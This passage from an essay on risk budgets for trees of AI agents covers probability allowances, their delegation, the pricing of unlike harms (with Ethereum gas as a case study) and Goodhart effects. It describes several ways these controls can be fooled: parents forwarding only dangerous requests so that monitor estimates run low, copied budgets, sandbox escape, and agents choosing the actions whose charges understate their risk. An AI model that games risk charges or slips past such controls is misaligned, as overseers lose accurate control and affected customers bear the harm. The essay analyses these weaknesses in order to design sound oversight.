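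That gain depends on two assumptions. First, the simulation assumed that the charge stays at 1% however many candidates the parent compares. A wider search could select a riskier draft, for instance if the highest-scoring drafts skip a safety check. Second, it assumed a perfect sandbox. If each subagent had a 0.1% chance of escaping, 14 of them could add up to 1.4% of risk that would not appear in any ledger.

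### The theorem and its proof

Let $H_i$ be the event that the $i$th approved action causes a disaster, and let $a_i$ be its charge. Let $\mathcal{F}_{i-1}$ stand for everything the governor could observe before approving the action, including all the information that went into selecting it. The governor must choose each charge so that

$$P(H_i \mid \mathcal{F}_{i-1}) \le a_i,$$

and must never let the charges add up to more than the allowance $\delta$. Wang proves that the chance of any disaster during the task is then at most $\delta$. The agents may create subagents in any pattern and stop whenever they like, and their failures may be related in any way.

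The proof uses the union bound, also called Boole's inequality, which states that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances. The sum can be too high, because it counts a case with two disasters twice, but it can't be too low. The whole argument fits on one line:

$$P\Big(\bigcup_i H_i\Big) \le \sum_i P(H_i) = \sum_i E\big[P(H_i \mid \mathcal{F}_{i-1})\big] \le E\Big[\sum_i a_i\Big] \le \delta.$$

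The first step is the union bound. The second rewrites the chance of a disaster from action $i$ as an average over the possible histories before it. The third holds because the chance in each history is at most the charge. The last holds because the total of the charges never exceeds $\delta$ in any history, so its average can't either. The argument works for the first $n$ actions whatever $n$ is, so it also covers a task with no fixed end.

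Suppose the boiler firm gives its office agent an allowance of 1% for a task:

| Request | Charge | Decision | Allowance left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send customer data to the accountant | 0.2% | allowed | 0.8% |
| Change the live booking system | 0.3% | allowed | 0.5% |
| Delete old backups | 0.4% | allowed | 0.1% |
| Give a contractor remote access | 0.2% | refused | 0.1% |

The agent could still ask for more limited access for the contractor, if the governor can justify a charge of 0.1%.

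The three approved charges total 0.9%. If each charge is the exact chance of its disaster, the true chance of at least one disaster lies between 0.4% and 0.9%. It is 0.9% if no two disasters can happen together, and 0.4% if the two less likely disasters happen only when the most likely one does. If the three are independent, it is 0.897%. The total is never below the true chance, so the governor doesn't need information about how the disasters are related.

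The guarantee covers a single task. If the firm ran 100 independent tasks a year, each with the full 1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 63%. To keep the whole year within 1%, the firm would have to limit each task to 0.01% or have all the tasks draw on one budget for the year. Apple's limits on privacy loss have the same problem because they reset every day.

Control engineers have divided up a chance of failure this way for years. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) credits the idea of risk allocation to work by Ono and Williams in 2008. A planner starts with a total chance of failure and gives each constraint on the machine's state a share of it, choosing the shares that let the plan best meet its objective. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026) still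 uses the same inequality. Wang adds a way to divide the total among a tree of agents whose shape nobody knows beforehand.

*Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part 1)* (2019) describes the method's main weakness, which is that the split can be quite conservative when the constraints are correlated. Suppose five actions each have a 0.2% chance of disaster, all because the language model behind them might have the same flaw. The combined chance of disaster is still 0.2%, but adding the five chances gives 1%, so the ledger blocks a sixth action that would have added no risk.

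### Dividing the allowance without copying it

The governor doesn't have to keep the whole allowance in one place. A parent with balance $B_v$ may spend $s_v$ on its own actions and give balances $B_u$ to its children, provided that

$$s_v + \sum_u B_u \le B_v.$$

This applies Ye and Tan's conservation rule for tokens to a probability. If the office agent has a budget of 1% and uses 0.2% itself, it might give the payments agent 0.5% and the records agent 0.3%. The payments agent could then pass 0.2% to a subagent of its own and keep 0.3%. Subagents that stay in the sandbox need no share.

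If an agent could copy its unspent budget, the copies could together spend more than the limit. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Chu Wang, 2026) describes a protocol that guards against this when an agent produces modified versions of itself. The protocol retires the old agent in the same step that activates its successors, whose combined budgets can't exceed what the old agent had left. Restoring an agent from an earlier version doesn't give back the budget it had already spent.

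Programming languages can help a little with enforcing a budget. Delegation Risk Framework's *Linear Logic & Type Systems* suggests storing a budget as a type of value that a program can split or use up but can't duplicate, which Rust allows. A program that tried to spend the same budget twice would then fail to compile. But the compiler can't check budgets that the system allocates while it is running, and a tree of agents allocates most of its budgets then.

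### Estimates that survive selection

The theorem depends heavily on the condition that each charge holds given everything that went into selecting the action. An estimate can be right on average and still fail this condition.

Wang gives a counterexample. Suppose half of all requests are harmless and the other half each have a 0.4% chance of causing a disaster. A monitor that reports 0.2% for every request is correct on average. But if the parent agent can tell the two kinds apart and forwards only the dangerous ones, every request that reaches the governor has twice the reported chance of disaster. The governor subtracts 0.2% from its allowance for each request, so with an allowance of 1% it approves five, and their true chances add up to 2%.

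Even a well-meaning parent agent might handle easy cases itself and pass on only the difficult or suspicious ones. The boiler firm's office agent could pay regular suppliers through standing orders, leaving the payments agent with only invoices from strangers. If the firm had estimated the risk of forgery from all its past invoices, it would deduct too little from the risk budget for nearly every payment the payments agent made.

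Selection at several levels makes the error worse. Suppose one request in eight is dangerous, and three levels of agents each discard half of the requests they receive, dropping only harmless ones. Only dangerous requests remain, so the final estimate is too low by a factor of eight. If a parent instead forwards only the safest requests, the estimates are too high, which wastes allowance but keeps the guarantee.

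A similar problem arises in statistics, where a method can guarantee that its predicted ranges will contain the true value for 90% of people overall, yet be wrong far more often for a particular kind of person. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that no method can give an exact guarantee for each individual without assumptions about how the data arise. When people's characteristics vary continuously, any method with such a guarantee must give uselessly wide ranges, according to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025). These results concern predictions rather than disasters, but they suggest that a governor will need assumptions about how the agents choose, as well as past records, to set valid charges for every possible history.

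Wang leaves open how to find valid charges, but states that a score from a trained monitor isn't enough by itself. Possible starting points are calibrating the estimates within fixed categories of request, or using statistical upper limits that stay valid however long data collection continues. Either could fail if conditions change or an attacker adapts.

Estimating the risk in each category also takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the risk in one category is below 0.2%, a firm would need about 1,500 independent past cases without a disaster, all selected the way its agents select cases now. A new model might select differently, and the firm would then have to start the count again. Even with enough cases, the 5% chance that the estimate is wrong is larger than the whole 1% allowance, so the firm could only guarantee a risk of "at most 1%, if the estimates are right".

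### How authority spreads

Without a shared allowance, the risk depends on how readily agents pass authority on. Suppose each agent with authority creates an average of $m$ candidates in the sandbox, and each candidate has a probability $s$ of receiving authority itself. The authority reproduction number is

$$\mathcal{R}_A = ms,$$

the average number of new authority-holding agents per existing one, much like the number of new infections per case in an epidemic. An agent that creates three candidates and promotes 20% of them has a reproduction number of 0.6.

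Wang calculated the chance of at least one disaster in the tree, assuming each agent with authority fails independently with the same small probability. The 0.45% in the table follows from the same equation but isn't among the published figures.

| Authority reproduction number | Chance of disaster if each agent's risk is 0.5% | Chance of disaster if each agent's risk is 0.001% |
| --- | --- | --- |
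| 0.6 | 1.23% | 0.0025% |
| 1 | 9.68% | 0.45% |
| 1.4 | 51.86% | 51.10% |

When the reproduction number is below one, chains of authority die out quickly. At 0.6, a tree contains on average $1/(1-0.6) = 2.5$ agents with authority, so the total risk is about 2.5 times the risk from one agent. Making each agent 500 times safer makes the whole tree almost 500 times safer.

At exactly one, chains still die out, but some become very long. The total risk shrinks only with the square root of each agent's risk, so the same 500-fold reduction in each agent's risk reduces the tree's total risk only about 22-fold.

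If the reproduction number is above one, a chain may never die out. At 1.4, the chance of this is 51.10%, and an endless series of risky actions eventually leads to a disaster, however small the risk of each action. Making the agents safer then hardly helps, so the owner would have to promote fewer of them.

The governor's allowance prevents this in all three cases because it is finite. If each grant uses 0.2% and the allowance is 1%, no tree can contain more than five agents with authority. The average tree stays within five only if the reproduction number is at most 0.8. But tree sizes vary a lot. If the number of new agents follows a Poisson distribution, as in Wang's calculations, about one task in five would need more than five grants at 0.8, and the governor would refuse every grant after the fifth.

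Wang also extends the model to agents with different roles, and derives a price for risk and a price for computing. If the price of risk were 50 dollars per 0.1%, a deployment with a charge of 0.2% would be worth permitting only if it added at least 100 dollars of value after computing costs. A plan based on these prices keeps the average total charge within the allowance over many tasks, but the governor still has to enforce the limit on each task.

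Both of Wang's numerical studies are synthetic and involve no real agents. Real agents that share a model or a tool may fail together. If there is a 1% chance of a shared flaw that always causes a disaster, the total risk is at least 1%, however safe the agents are otherwise. Real systems also limit how deep a tree can grow, so chains can't be endless. Wang treats the reproduction number as a diagnostic. He proposes testing the method on banking tasks in a simulated environment and comparing it with unlimited spawning and with charges at creation.

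### Comparison with a privacy budget

| | Privacy budget | Disaster allowance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What it limits | the evidence that answers give about one person | the chance of any listed disaster during a task |
| Where the charge comes from | a proof about noise the system adds | an estimate about the world |
| Adaptive choices | each charge must hold whatever the earlier answers were | each charge must hold given everything behind the selection |
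| Dependence | fresh noise for each answer | failures may be related in any way |
| Growth with the number of actions | proportional at worst, closer to the square root for many small charges | proportional |

Probability gives different kinds of actions a common unit, so one budget can cover both an email and a deletion without an explicit exchange rate. But the owner has already compared their outcomes by deciding which ones count as disasters. If a leaked customer list and a lost database both count, a 0.2% chance of either uses the same amount of the budget, even if the firm would much rather lose the database. The risk of any harm that falls short of a disaster doesn't count against the budget.

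A bigger difference is where the charges come from. A privacy charge can come from a proof because the algorithm itself supplies the randomness, as Steinke (2022) explains in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*. No such proof can give the chance that an invoice is forged, so the firm has to estimate it, and experience corrects a bad estimate slowly. If the true chance of disaster were 2% per task, twice the allowance, the firm would still have a 13% chance of completing 100 tasks without a disaster.

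The privacy and risk rules for adaptive choices look almost identical. Whitehouse and colleagues require each query to meet its privacy bound given the outputs of all earlier ones, and Wang requires each action to meet its risk bound given the history. Privacy systems can satisfy the rule by design, because they draw fresh noise after the analyst has chosen the question, and no choice of question makes that noise less protective. But an agent's choice of action can change the chance of harm, as the forwarded-requests counterexample shows. One action can also make the next more dangerous, which section 8 covers.

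An advantage of the disaster allowance is that the union bound holds even when agents' mistakes are not independent, which matters because agents that run on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes.

Advanced composition can bound total privacy loss well below the sum of the individual losses because those losses partly cancel out. A budget for the chance of a disaster gets no comparable reduction, since a harmless email can't undo a leak.

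A more sophisticated formula than the union bound wouldn't help much. If an agent takes 100 actions, each with a 0.01% chance of disaster, the union bound gives a total chance of at most 1%. If the actions were provably independent, the exact figure would be 0.995%. The bound is far too high only when failures tend to happen together, and the governor would have to know how the failures are related to use a lower figure.

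A disaster allowance is therefore closer to delta, the part of a privacy guarantee that covers rare failures, than to epsilon. Even advanced composition adds up the queries' own deltas, and the informal version of Steinke's proof uses the union bound. Whitehouse and colleagues' filter keeps a separate running total of the deltas and stops the analysis when that total reaches its limit. Progressive Risk Vesting does the same with the chance of a disaster.

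The analogy holds for this bookkeeping, even when agents choose their actions as they go, but it fails for the charges. To get a charge as reliable as delta, the system would have to supply the randomness, as a privacy system does. Suppose it picked one in 500 payment requests at random to let through unreviewed, and sent the rest to a reviewer who never made mistakes. Each request would then have at most a 0.2% chance of causing a disaster, however the agent chose it. A human reviewer can make mistakes, so the firm would have to estimate how often that person misses a forged invoice, and the charge would again depend on the outside world.

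## Who sets the exchange rates between unlike risks?

A weight is the exchange rate that converts one kind of risk into budget units. Probability works as a common unit for harms the owner has already listed as disasters, but most of an agent's possible mistakes are milder. To count a leaked address and a bad purchase against the same budget, someone has to put a dollar value on the leak.

### The same export at two weights

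Suppose the boiler firm gives its office agent a budget of 100 units, and the agent tries to export 1,000 customer records to a marketing company. At a weight of 0.05 units per record, the export uses 50 units and the system allows it. If only the weight changes, to 0.2 units per record, the export uses 200 units and the system blocks it.

| Weight per record | Charge for 1,000 records | Decision | Most records the budget can cover |
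| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 50 | allowed | 2,000 |
| 0.10 | 100 | allowed, using the whole budget | 1,000 |
| 0.11 | 110 | refused | 909 |
| 0.20 | 200 | refused | 500 |

The owner could also allow the export at a weight of 0.2 by raising the budget to 200 units, but that would double the budget available for payments and deletions as well. Changing a weight affects only one kind of action, so it is easy to do without anyone noticing.

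### When a weighted sum is valid

A weighted sum multiplies each quantity by its weight and adds the results. If an action exposes $r$ records and puts $d$ dollars at risk, its charge is

$$c = w_r r + w_d d.$$

Multi-attribute utility theory deals with choices that involve several goals at once. In *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a standard work on the theory, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out the conditions for scoring options by addition.

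One condition is preferential independence, which means that the rate at which someone would trade two quantities must not depend on the levels of the others. Suppose the boiler firm also stores customers' door codes for its engineers. The owner might pay 2 dollars to keep one address private while the codes are safe, but 50 dollars if the codes have leaked, because a burglar could use the two together. No single weight for an address would then be correct. If there are at least three quantities and every group of them meets this condition, then, given some technical assumptions, a sum can represent the owner's preferences among outcomes that are certain. Even then, the first record exposed may matter more than the thousandth, whereas a flat charge of 0.05 units per record counts them all equally.

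When outcomes are uncertain, a weighted sum requires a stricter condition, additive independence. The owner's preferences may depend on how likely each harm is, but not on whether the harms happen together. In one gamble, a coin toss decides whether the firm leaks its customer list or loses its booking system. In a second, heads means that both happen and tails means that neither does. Each harm has a 50% chance in both gambles, so a weighted sum rates them equally. But if each harm alone would cost 10,000 dollars, while both together would ruin the firm and cost 60,000, the firm loses 10,000 dollars for certain in the first gamble and 30,000 on average in the second.

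Keeney and Raiffa also give a formula that applies under a weaker condition and adds a term for the interaction. In this example the extra term would be 40,000 dollars. A ledger that used this formula would have to charge 10,000 dollars for whichever harm came first and 50,000 for the second, so it could not use a fixed price list.

The effect of a weight also depends on the range of the quantity it applies to. Suppose the owner says that privacy matters twice as much as money, and gives them weights of 2/3 and 1/3. The agent can pay out at most 500 dollars, and the firm has 1,000 customer records. If each weight applies to the full range, one record counts for $(2/3)/1000$ and one dollar for $(1/3)/500$. These are equal, so a record is worth a dollar. If the firm grows to 10,000 records and the weights stay the same, a record is worth only ten cents, even though nobody cares less about privacy.

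"Twice as much" therefore means little by itself. A better question for the owner is how much worse exposing all 1,000 records would be than losing all 500 dollars.

### Buying a grave act with small savings

In a weighted sum, a small amount of one risk makes up for a large amount of another, which is called compensation. Suppose payments use one unit per 10 dollars and exports use 0.05 units per record. On a busy day, the office agent pays suppliers 600 dollars and has 40 units left, so the system refuses to export 1,000 records, which would use 50 units. On a quiet day, the agent pays nobody and the system allows the export. The export would expose customers equally on both days, but the system's decision depends on how much the agent has paid suppliers.

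If the owner only wants to limit total loss and the weights are correct, this is the right result, because 50 units of harm are equally bad wherever they come from. But the owner may have allowed 1,000 dollars of routine payments because they posed little danger, without meaning to let the agent exchange that allowance for 2,000 customer records.

Compensation makes more sense in the choices that utility theory usually covers. A house buyer who accepts a longer commute gets a bigger garden in return, but the boiler firm's customers get nothing when the firm spends less on pumps. Some designs limit compensation with minimum rules, such as AgentAudit's cap on the total when security is terrible. Section 8 returns to those designs.

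### AURA's single score

*AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) describes a framework that combines many dimensions of an agent's action into one risk score. Like a trust score, this score isn't a budget, but it needs weights for the same reason.

A language model first identifies the context of the action, such as an untrusted website, and the relevant dimensions of risk, such as privacy. It then gives each combination of context $c$ and dimension $d$ a score $s_{c,d}$ from 0 to 1. The total is

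$$\gamma = 100 \times \frac{\sum_d u_d \sum_c p_{c|d}\, s_{c,d}}{\sum_d u_d},$$

where $u_d$ is the weight of the dimension and $p_{c|d}$ is the weight of the context within it. With the sample thresholds, AURA approves actions that score below 30, adds safeguards between 30 and 60, and blocks the action or asks a person from 60 upwards.

In the worked example, an agent is about to submit a sign-up form on an untrusted website. The form scores 80 for consent, 72 for autonomy and 55 for reversibility, and the other two dimensions are privacy and cascading impact. The total is 58, so the agent must confirm the user's email address and identity before submitting the form.

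Satta Chiris and Mishra don't give the weights used to calculate the 58. If all five dimensions start with equal weights, doubling the weight on consent raises the total to about 62, and AURA would block the form or pass it to a person. Raising that weight by half would be enough, since it brings the total to exactly 60. Doubling the weights on privacy and cascading impact instead would lower the total to about 53.

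Choosing the dimensions has the same effect as choosing weights. With equal weights, adding five dimensions on which the form is harmless would cut its score from 58 to 29, and AURA would approve it automatically. This matters because a language model can generate dimensions during the assessment. Satta Chiris and Mishra also suggest giving 50% of the weight to universal dimensions, 40% to industry-specific ones and 10% to those specific to the action. A danger specific to one action could then get the maximum score and add only 10 points to the total.

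An average can also hide one very bad score. An action that scores 100 on one dimension and 10 on the other four averages 28, low enough for automatic approval. AURA calculates the variance of the scores to catch such cases, and recommends reviewing the outlier when the total is low but the variance is high. This action would score 72 out of 100 on AURA's optional scale for how concentrated the risk is. The check should help, though someone has to choose its threshold too. Satta Chiris and Mishra report no experiment on whether higher scores go with more harm, so there is no evidence yet about which weights are right.

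Exchange rates can remain even when each risk has its own limit. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, divide an AI system's risk into parts that come from its data, hardware and model. They add the three parts into a total but also test each against its own limit. If every limit is 10, risks of 25, 2 and 2 would fit a combined limit of 30 but break the limit on data. However, CENTRY separates risks by source rather than by kind of harm. It defines risk with a single loss function that assigns a number to every possible outcome, which sets an exchange rate between a leaked address and a lost booking before anyone checks a limit.

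### Can every harm have a price?

Some philosophers think that certain values have no exchange rate. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that two options can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better than the other and they aren't equally good.

The usual test of whether two options are equal is to improve one slightly. Suppose the boiler firm's owner can't say whether it would be worse to leak 1,000 addresses or to lose a month of bookings. If the two were equally bad, losing one day fewer of bookings would make the lost bookings the lesser harm. But the owner may still be unable to rank them, which suggests that they weren't equal. A weighted sum can't represent this lack of ranking, just as the points in section 1 couldn't represent two grants that have no ranking.

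Raz also thought that refusing to trade something can be part of valuing it. Someone who would give up a friend for enough money doesn't have a friendship in the full sense. By the same reasoning, customers who trusted the firm with their door codes might object to putting a price on the codes at all.

Ruth Chang agrees that such options are neither better, worse nor equal, but thinks they can still be compared. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues for a fourth relation, in which two options are "on a par". Her example compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Mozart was clearly more creative than a terrible painter, and a series of slightly better painters could lead from that painter to Michelangelo. Chang doubts that one small improvement could turn a painter who can be compared with Mozart into one who can't, so she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable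 too. John Broome explains such cases differently, arguing that "better than" is vague, like "bald". On any of these views, a weight of exactly 0.05 is more precise than the owner's values.

The main reply is that the firm can't avoid exchange rates, because its decisions imply them. If it hands over 1,000 records to save 100 dollars of staff time, it treats a record as worth at most 10 cents. If it spends 900 dollars in the same week to stop 300 similar records from leaking, it treats a record as worth at least 3 dollars. Writing the rates down would expose the contradiction, and the firm could then protect more records for the same money. Customers and auditors can also challenge written rates more easily than rates they have to infer from the firm's decisions.

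I think both sides have a point here, and they are less far apart than they look.

Each of the firm's decisions limits the rate from only one side, and a consistent set of decisions can fit a wide range of weights. The owner doesn't have to choose a single weight from that range. Suppose any weight from 0.05 to 0.2 units per record seems reasonable. With 100 units left, an export of up to 500 records fits the budget even at the highest weight, and an export of more than 2,000 exceeds it even at the lowest. The system can decide those cases alone and ask a person about the ones in between. To be safe, it should use the highest weight when deducting units for exports it allows automatically. This approach interrupts the owner more often than using a single weight would.

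### One unit for everything on Ethereum

Ethereum's engineers have maintained such exchange rates for years. Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared record that many computers, called nodes, keep identical copies of. People can store programs, called smart contracts, on it and run them by sending transactions. Ethereum processes transactions in batches called blocks, about one every 12 seconds. Every node repeats the work, so one slow transaction slows them all down.

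To prevent overload, Ethereum charges for each instruction a program runs, in a unit called gas. The sender of a transaction sets a gas limit, which works as a budget. If the program uses it up, Ethereum undoes the program's changes but keeps the fee. Each block also has a gas limit.

*Broken Metre* (Perez and Livshits, 2020) describes an Ethereum program that multiplies 2 by 3 and stores the answer. The program uses 20,014 gas, including 5 for the multiplication and 20,000 for storing the answer in a new location. Every transaction also uses a fixed 21,000 gas, which brings the total to 41,014. Gas is therefore a weighted sum of computing, storage and other resources, and Ethereum's developers choose the weights.

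The original prices were meant to make one unit of gas correspond to about a microsecond of work. Perez and Livshits measured how long simple arithmetic took in practice:

| Instruction | Price in gas | Average time (nanoseconds) | Gas per microsecond |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Add | 3 | 82 | 36.5 |
| Multiply | 5 | 97 | 51.6 |
| Divide | 5 | 476 | 10.5 |
| Raise to a power | about 51 | 288 | 177.1 |

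Division costs the same as multiplication but takes about five times as long. Both are among the easiest instructions to price, because they don't read from or write to the disk.

### The attacks of 2016

In September 2016, an attacker flooded Ethereum with transactions that used an instruction called EXTCODESIZE, which looks up the size of another program. Each use cost 20 gas, and about 1,500 uses cost less than a cent, but every use forced nodes to search their disks. When Perez and Livshits replayed the malicious transactions, each took around 20 to 80 seconds, compared with a few milliseconds for an average transaction. The attack cut the rate at which Ethereum produced blocks by more than half. The gas limits held throughout but gave little protection, because the gas charge for EXTCODESIZE was far too low.

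A second attack soon followed, using SUICIDE, an instruction that deletes a contract and sends the contract's money to another address, creating that address if necessary. The instruction was free, so the attacker could create huge numbers of accounts very cheaply and fill up the nodes' memory. Developers responded to both attacks by raising the price of EXTCODESIZE from 20 to 700 gas and the price of SUICIDE from 0 to 5,000, plus the usual charge for a new account.

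The new prices matched some resources better than others. Perez and Livshits calculated the correlation between gas and each resource, where 1 is a perfect match. It rose from 0.775 to 0.907 for storage and from 0.545 to 0.755 for memory, but fell slightly for processor time, from 0.528 to 0.507. Processor time was clearly the worst match, but 0.507 is too high for their description of it as seemingly "completely uncorrelated" with gas.

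Better fixed prices can't remove all of the error. In one test, the same contracts ran 24 to 33 times faster when the node already had the relevant data in memory. Perez and Livshits could still produce contracts that ran about 100 times slower than typical ones for the gas they used. The survey *Blockchain Attacks and Defenses* (2026) concludes that developers should treat gas prices as estimates that need regular measurement, rather than as constants.

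Ethereum's developers could measure their errors with a clock, but the boiler firm has no similar way to measure the harm from a leaked record. A weight that is 35 times too low could therefore stay in place for years.

### A separate market for blobs

Better prices don't solve every problem with a single unit. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, in *Multidimensional gas pricing* (2024), explains that gas treats resources as convertible when the network's real limits are separate. With prices $x_1$ and $x_2$ and a limit $N$, the gas limit requires

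$$x_1 \cdot \text{data} + x_2 \cdot \text{computation} < N,$$

while the condition for safety is often closer to

$$\max(x_1 \cdot \text{data},\ x_2 \cdot \text{computation}) < N.$$

Suppose the nodes can handle 100 units of data and 100 units of computation in the same block. A combined limit of 100 rejects a safe block with 80 of each. A combined limit of 200 accepts that block, but also an unsafe one with 150 units of data. Buterin estimates that measuring $n$ separate resources in a single unit could reduce the network's capacity by up to a factor of $n$.

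This became a practical problem because of rollups, which are cheaper networks that process transactions elsewhere and store data on Ethereum for security. Data cost 16 gas per byte and a block could hold 30 million gas, so a block could contain at most about 1.9 megabytes, while the average was 0.15 megabytes. Because the same weight set both the everyday price of data and the maximum block size, cutting it to a quarter would have helped rollups but also raised the maximum to 7.5 megabytes, which Buterin considered a huge risk.

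In March 2024, Ethereum gave rollups separate space in packets of about 125 kilobytes, called blobs. Blobs had their own limit of six per block and their own price, which rose or fell to keep average use at three per block. If every block was full, the price rose by about 12.5% per block. Rollups became about 100 times cheaper, while the largest possible block grew only from about 1.9 to 2.6 megabytes.

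The boiler firm's weight of 0.05 units per record likewise determines both how much of the budget an ordinary export of ten records uses and the most records the agent could export with a full budget, which is 2,000. If the owner wants small exports to use little of the budget but large ones to be impossible, a single weight can't achieve both.

Separate prices have drawbacks too. Buterin notes that developers can no longer always say which of two programs is more efficient, because the answer may depend on whether data or computation is expensive that day. A contract can also limit how much gas the contracts it calls may use, much as an agent gives a subagent part of its budget. With several kinds of gas, each call would need several limits, which existing contracts can't specify. Buterin describes one workaround, in which the calling contract sets a limit for one kind and gives the called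 contract the same percentage of every other kind.

### Repricing storage in 2026

Even correct weights go out of date when people's behaviour changes. *EVM Workloads in the Wild* (Heimbach and Babel, 2026) compared Ethereum during 2025 with Base, a rollup that uses the same price list. On Ethereum, writing to storage took 34.9% of the gas that programs used. On Base, the largest uses included reading from storage (29.2%) and computation (24.3%). Ethereum's mix also shifted towards computation as its gas limit doubled during the year. Heimbach and Babel conclude that the two networks need different relative prices, and that manual repricing has tended to lag behind changes in use.

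Gas is especially bad at pricing permanent effects. Computation occupies a node for a moment, but a new account stays on every node's disk indefinitely. In 2025, this permanent data, called state, grew by 435 gigabytes on Base and 30 gigabytes on Ethereum. Simple money transfers used 6.7% of Ethereum's gas but caused 15.4% of its state growth, because many of them created accounts.

Ethereum's developers last adjusted the prices for state in 2021, according to the Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026). Silva, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *EIP-8037*, propose much higher prices for creating it. They start from the amount of growth they are willing to accept, 120 gibibytes a year, and work backwards. They assume a limit of 150 million gas per block, half of it used for new state on average, and 2,628,000 blocks a year. The price per byte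 is then

$$\frac{75{,}000{,}000 \times 2{,}628{,}000}{120 \times 2^{30}} \approx 1{,}530 \text{ gas}.$$

The old prices ranged from about 200 to 313 gas per byte, depending on how a program created the data. Under the new method, every byte has the same price. A new account takes up 120 bytes, so its price rises from 25,000 to 183,600 gas.

An agent's owner could derive a weight in this way. If the firm can accept the export of at most 500 records per budget of 100 units, the weight should be at least 0.2 units per record. The calculation makes the judgement easier to see, but someone still has to choose the 500, just as Silva and colleagues had to choose 120 gibibytes.

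The proposal also counts state separately from everything else. A sender pays for both in one sum, but a block is full as soon as either total reaches the limit. Silva and colleagues prevent spending on state from satisfying a rule meant to limit data. That rule requires a transaction with a lot of data to count for a minimum amount towards the block's execution limit, which covers everything except state. Computation can count towards the minimum because it takes up the same limit. If state counted too, the cap on data would depend on the price of state and could weaken whenever developers changed that price.

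*EIP-7999* (Elowsson and Buterin, 2025), a draft proposal, would price more resources separately while letting the sender set one maximum fee. If senders had to set a maximum for each resource, a transaction could fail because one price rose, even though the sender had offered enough in total. The sender's money can pay for any resource, even though the resources themselves aren't interchangeable. For example, spare computing capacity can't hold more data.

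Changing the weights has been difficult because many contracts depend on the old ones. Developers cancelled a test in October 2026 after the security firm ChainSecurity warned about the effects on existing contracts, according to CryptoPotato's *Ethereum's Much-Awaited Glamsterdam Upgrade Finally Gets a December Test Date*. One Ethereum Foundation developer estimates the changes could affect about 15,000 contracts. In late November, developers still agreed to keep the proposal in Ethereum's next upgrade, Glamsterdam, and scheduled the upgrade for a public test network on December 15, The Block's *Ethereum devs schedule Glamsterdam upgrade for Hoodi testnet on Dec. 15* (2026) reports. They set no date for the main network, though CryptoPotato expects late January or early February.

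The Ethereum Foundation prepared for the change by replaying past transactions under the new prices and publishing a tool that shows which contracts might fail. The boiler firm could similarly use its ledger to replay last month's actions at a weight of 0.2, which would show the owner which exports the system would have refused.

### Who should choose?

A participant in the *EIP-8037* discussion thread says developers can either fix a gas price or let it adapt to usage until the network reaches a target. The blob price adapts this way, and it works because the people who want the space are the ones who pay for it. An adaptive price for exporting customer records would mostly reflect how much firms wanted to export them, because the customers would have no part in the bidding.

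The agent's developer could set the weights instead. A developer sees how an agent fails across many firms but doesn't know what a particular firm's records contain, so default weights written for a shop could be far too low for a clinic. Base's use of Ethereum's price list shows how badly weights taken from another system can fit.

The operator, here the boiler firm, knows its records better but has a reason to keep the weights low, because lower weights let the agent do more. AURA lets teams edit weights and other settings while the system is running, as their workload or appetite for risk changes. Teams can use these edits to correct mistakes or to get a refused action approved.

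Users have a similar conflict. In AURA's sign-up example, a user who keeps approving the agent's requests can teach it to handle future low-risk sign-ups without asking. That seems reasonable when the data belongs to the user. An employee of the boiler firm who approves every export saves time by putting customers' data at risk.

The two weights at the start of this section could both be accurate, for different people. Suppose that when a record leaks, the firm loses an average of 0.05 units through apologies and lost business, and the customer loses another 0.15 through fraud and nuisance. A firm that counts only its own losses will set the weight at 0.05, and the system will allow the export, but if the firm also counts the customer's losses, the weight rises to 0.2 and the system will refuse. An average can also understate the harm to some customers, such as one who is hiding from a violent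 former partner. Banerjee and Raju note that the same risk can lead to harms of different severity for different groups of users.

Customers can't realistically negotiate a weight with every firm that holds their address, so a law or a regulator would probably have to act for them, as bank regulators do when they set risk weights for loans. The regulator could set a minimum weight, but it would also have to limit the budget. Otherwise, with a minimum of 0.2 units per record, the boiler firm could raise its agent's budget from 100 units to 200, and the export of 1,000 records would still be allowed.

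## What happens when agents and their owners work to the budget?

A Goodhart effect occurs when a measure becomes less accurate once people or machines optimise against it. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to collapse when someone uses them for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall players may be better on average, but the tallest usually isn't the best. The charges in a risk budget are also imperfect measures, so an agent trying to get the most out of its budget will tend to favour actions whose charges are too low.

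### When a limit works like a goal

Most familiar examples of gaming a measure involve one that somebody is trying to raise. If a call centre pays its staff by the number of calls they finish, they will keep calls short whether or not they have solved the caller's problem. A budget, by contrast, only sets a maximum. The agent gains nothing by ending the day with budget to spare, and as long as there is plenty left, it has no reason to limit its charges.

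That changes when the agent has more work than the budget can cover. Suppose action $i$ adds value $v_i$ to the agent's task and has a charge of $c_i$, and the agent wants the most value for a total charge of at most $B$. If each action is small compared with the budget, the best plan is to take the actions for which

$$v_i - \lambda c_i > 0,$$

where $\lambda$ is the value that one more unit of budget would add. If the budget covers everything worth doing, $\lambda$ is zero and the charges don't affect the agent's choices. If the budget is too small for that, $\lambda$ is positive, and the agent chooses as if its owner had told it to keep charges down.

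An agent that does as much useful work as it can within its budget can end up favoring actions whose charges understate their risk, even if it doesn't know the true risk or want to cause harm. Suppose the boiler firm's office agent can settle a complaint by sending a refund, at a charge of 3 units, or by changing the customer's contract, at a charge of 2. If both work equally well and the budget is tight, it will change the contract. If changing a contract really carries a risk of 5, the agent will repeatedly choose the more dangerous option.

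### Right on average, wrong by half

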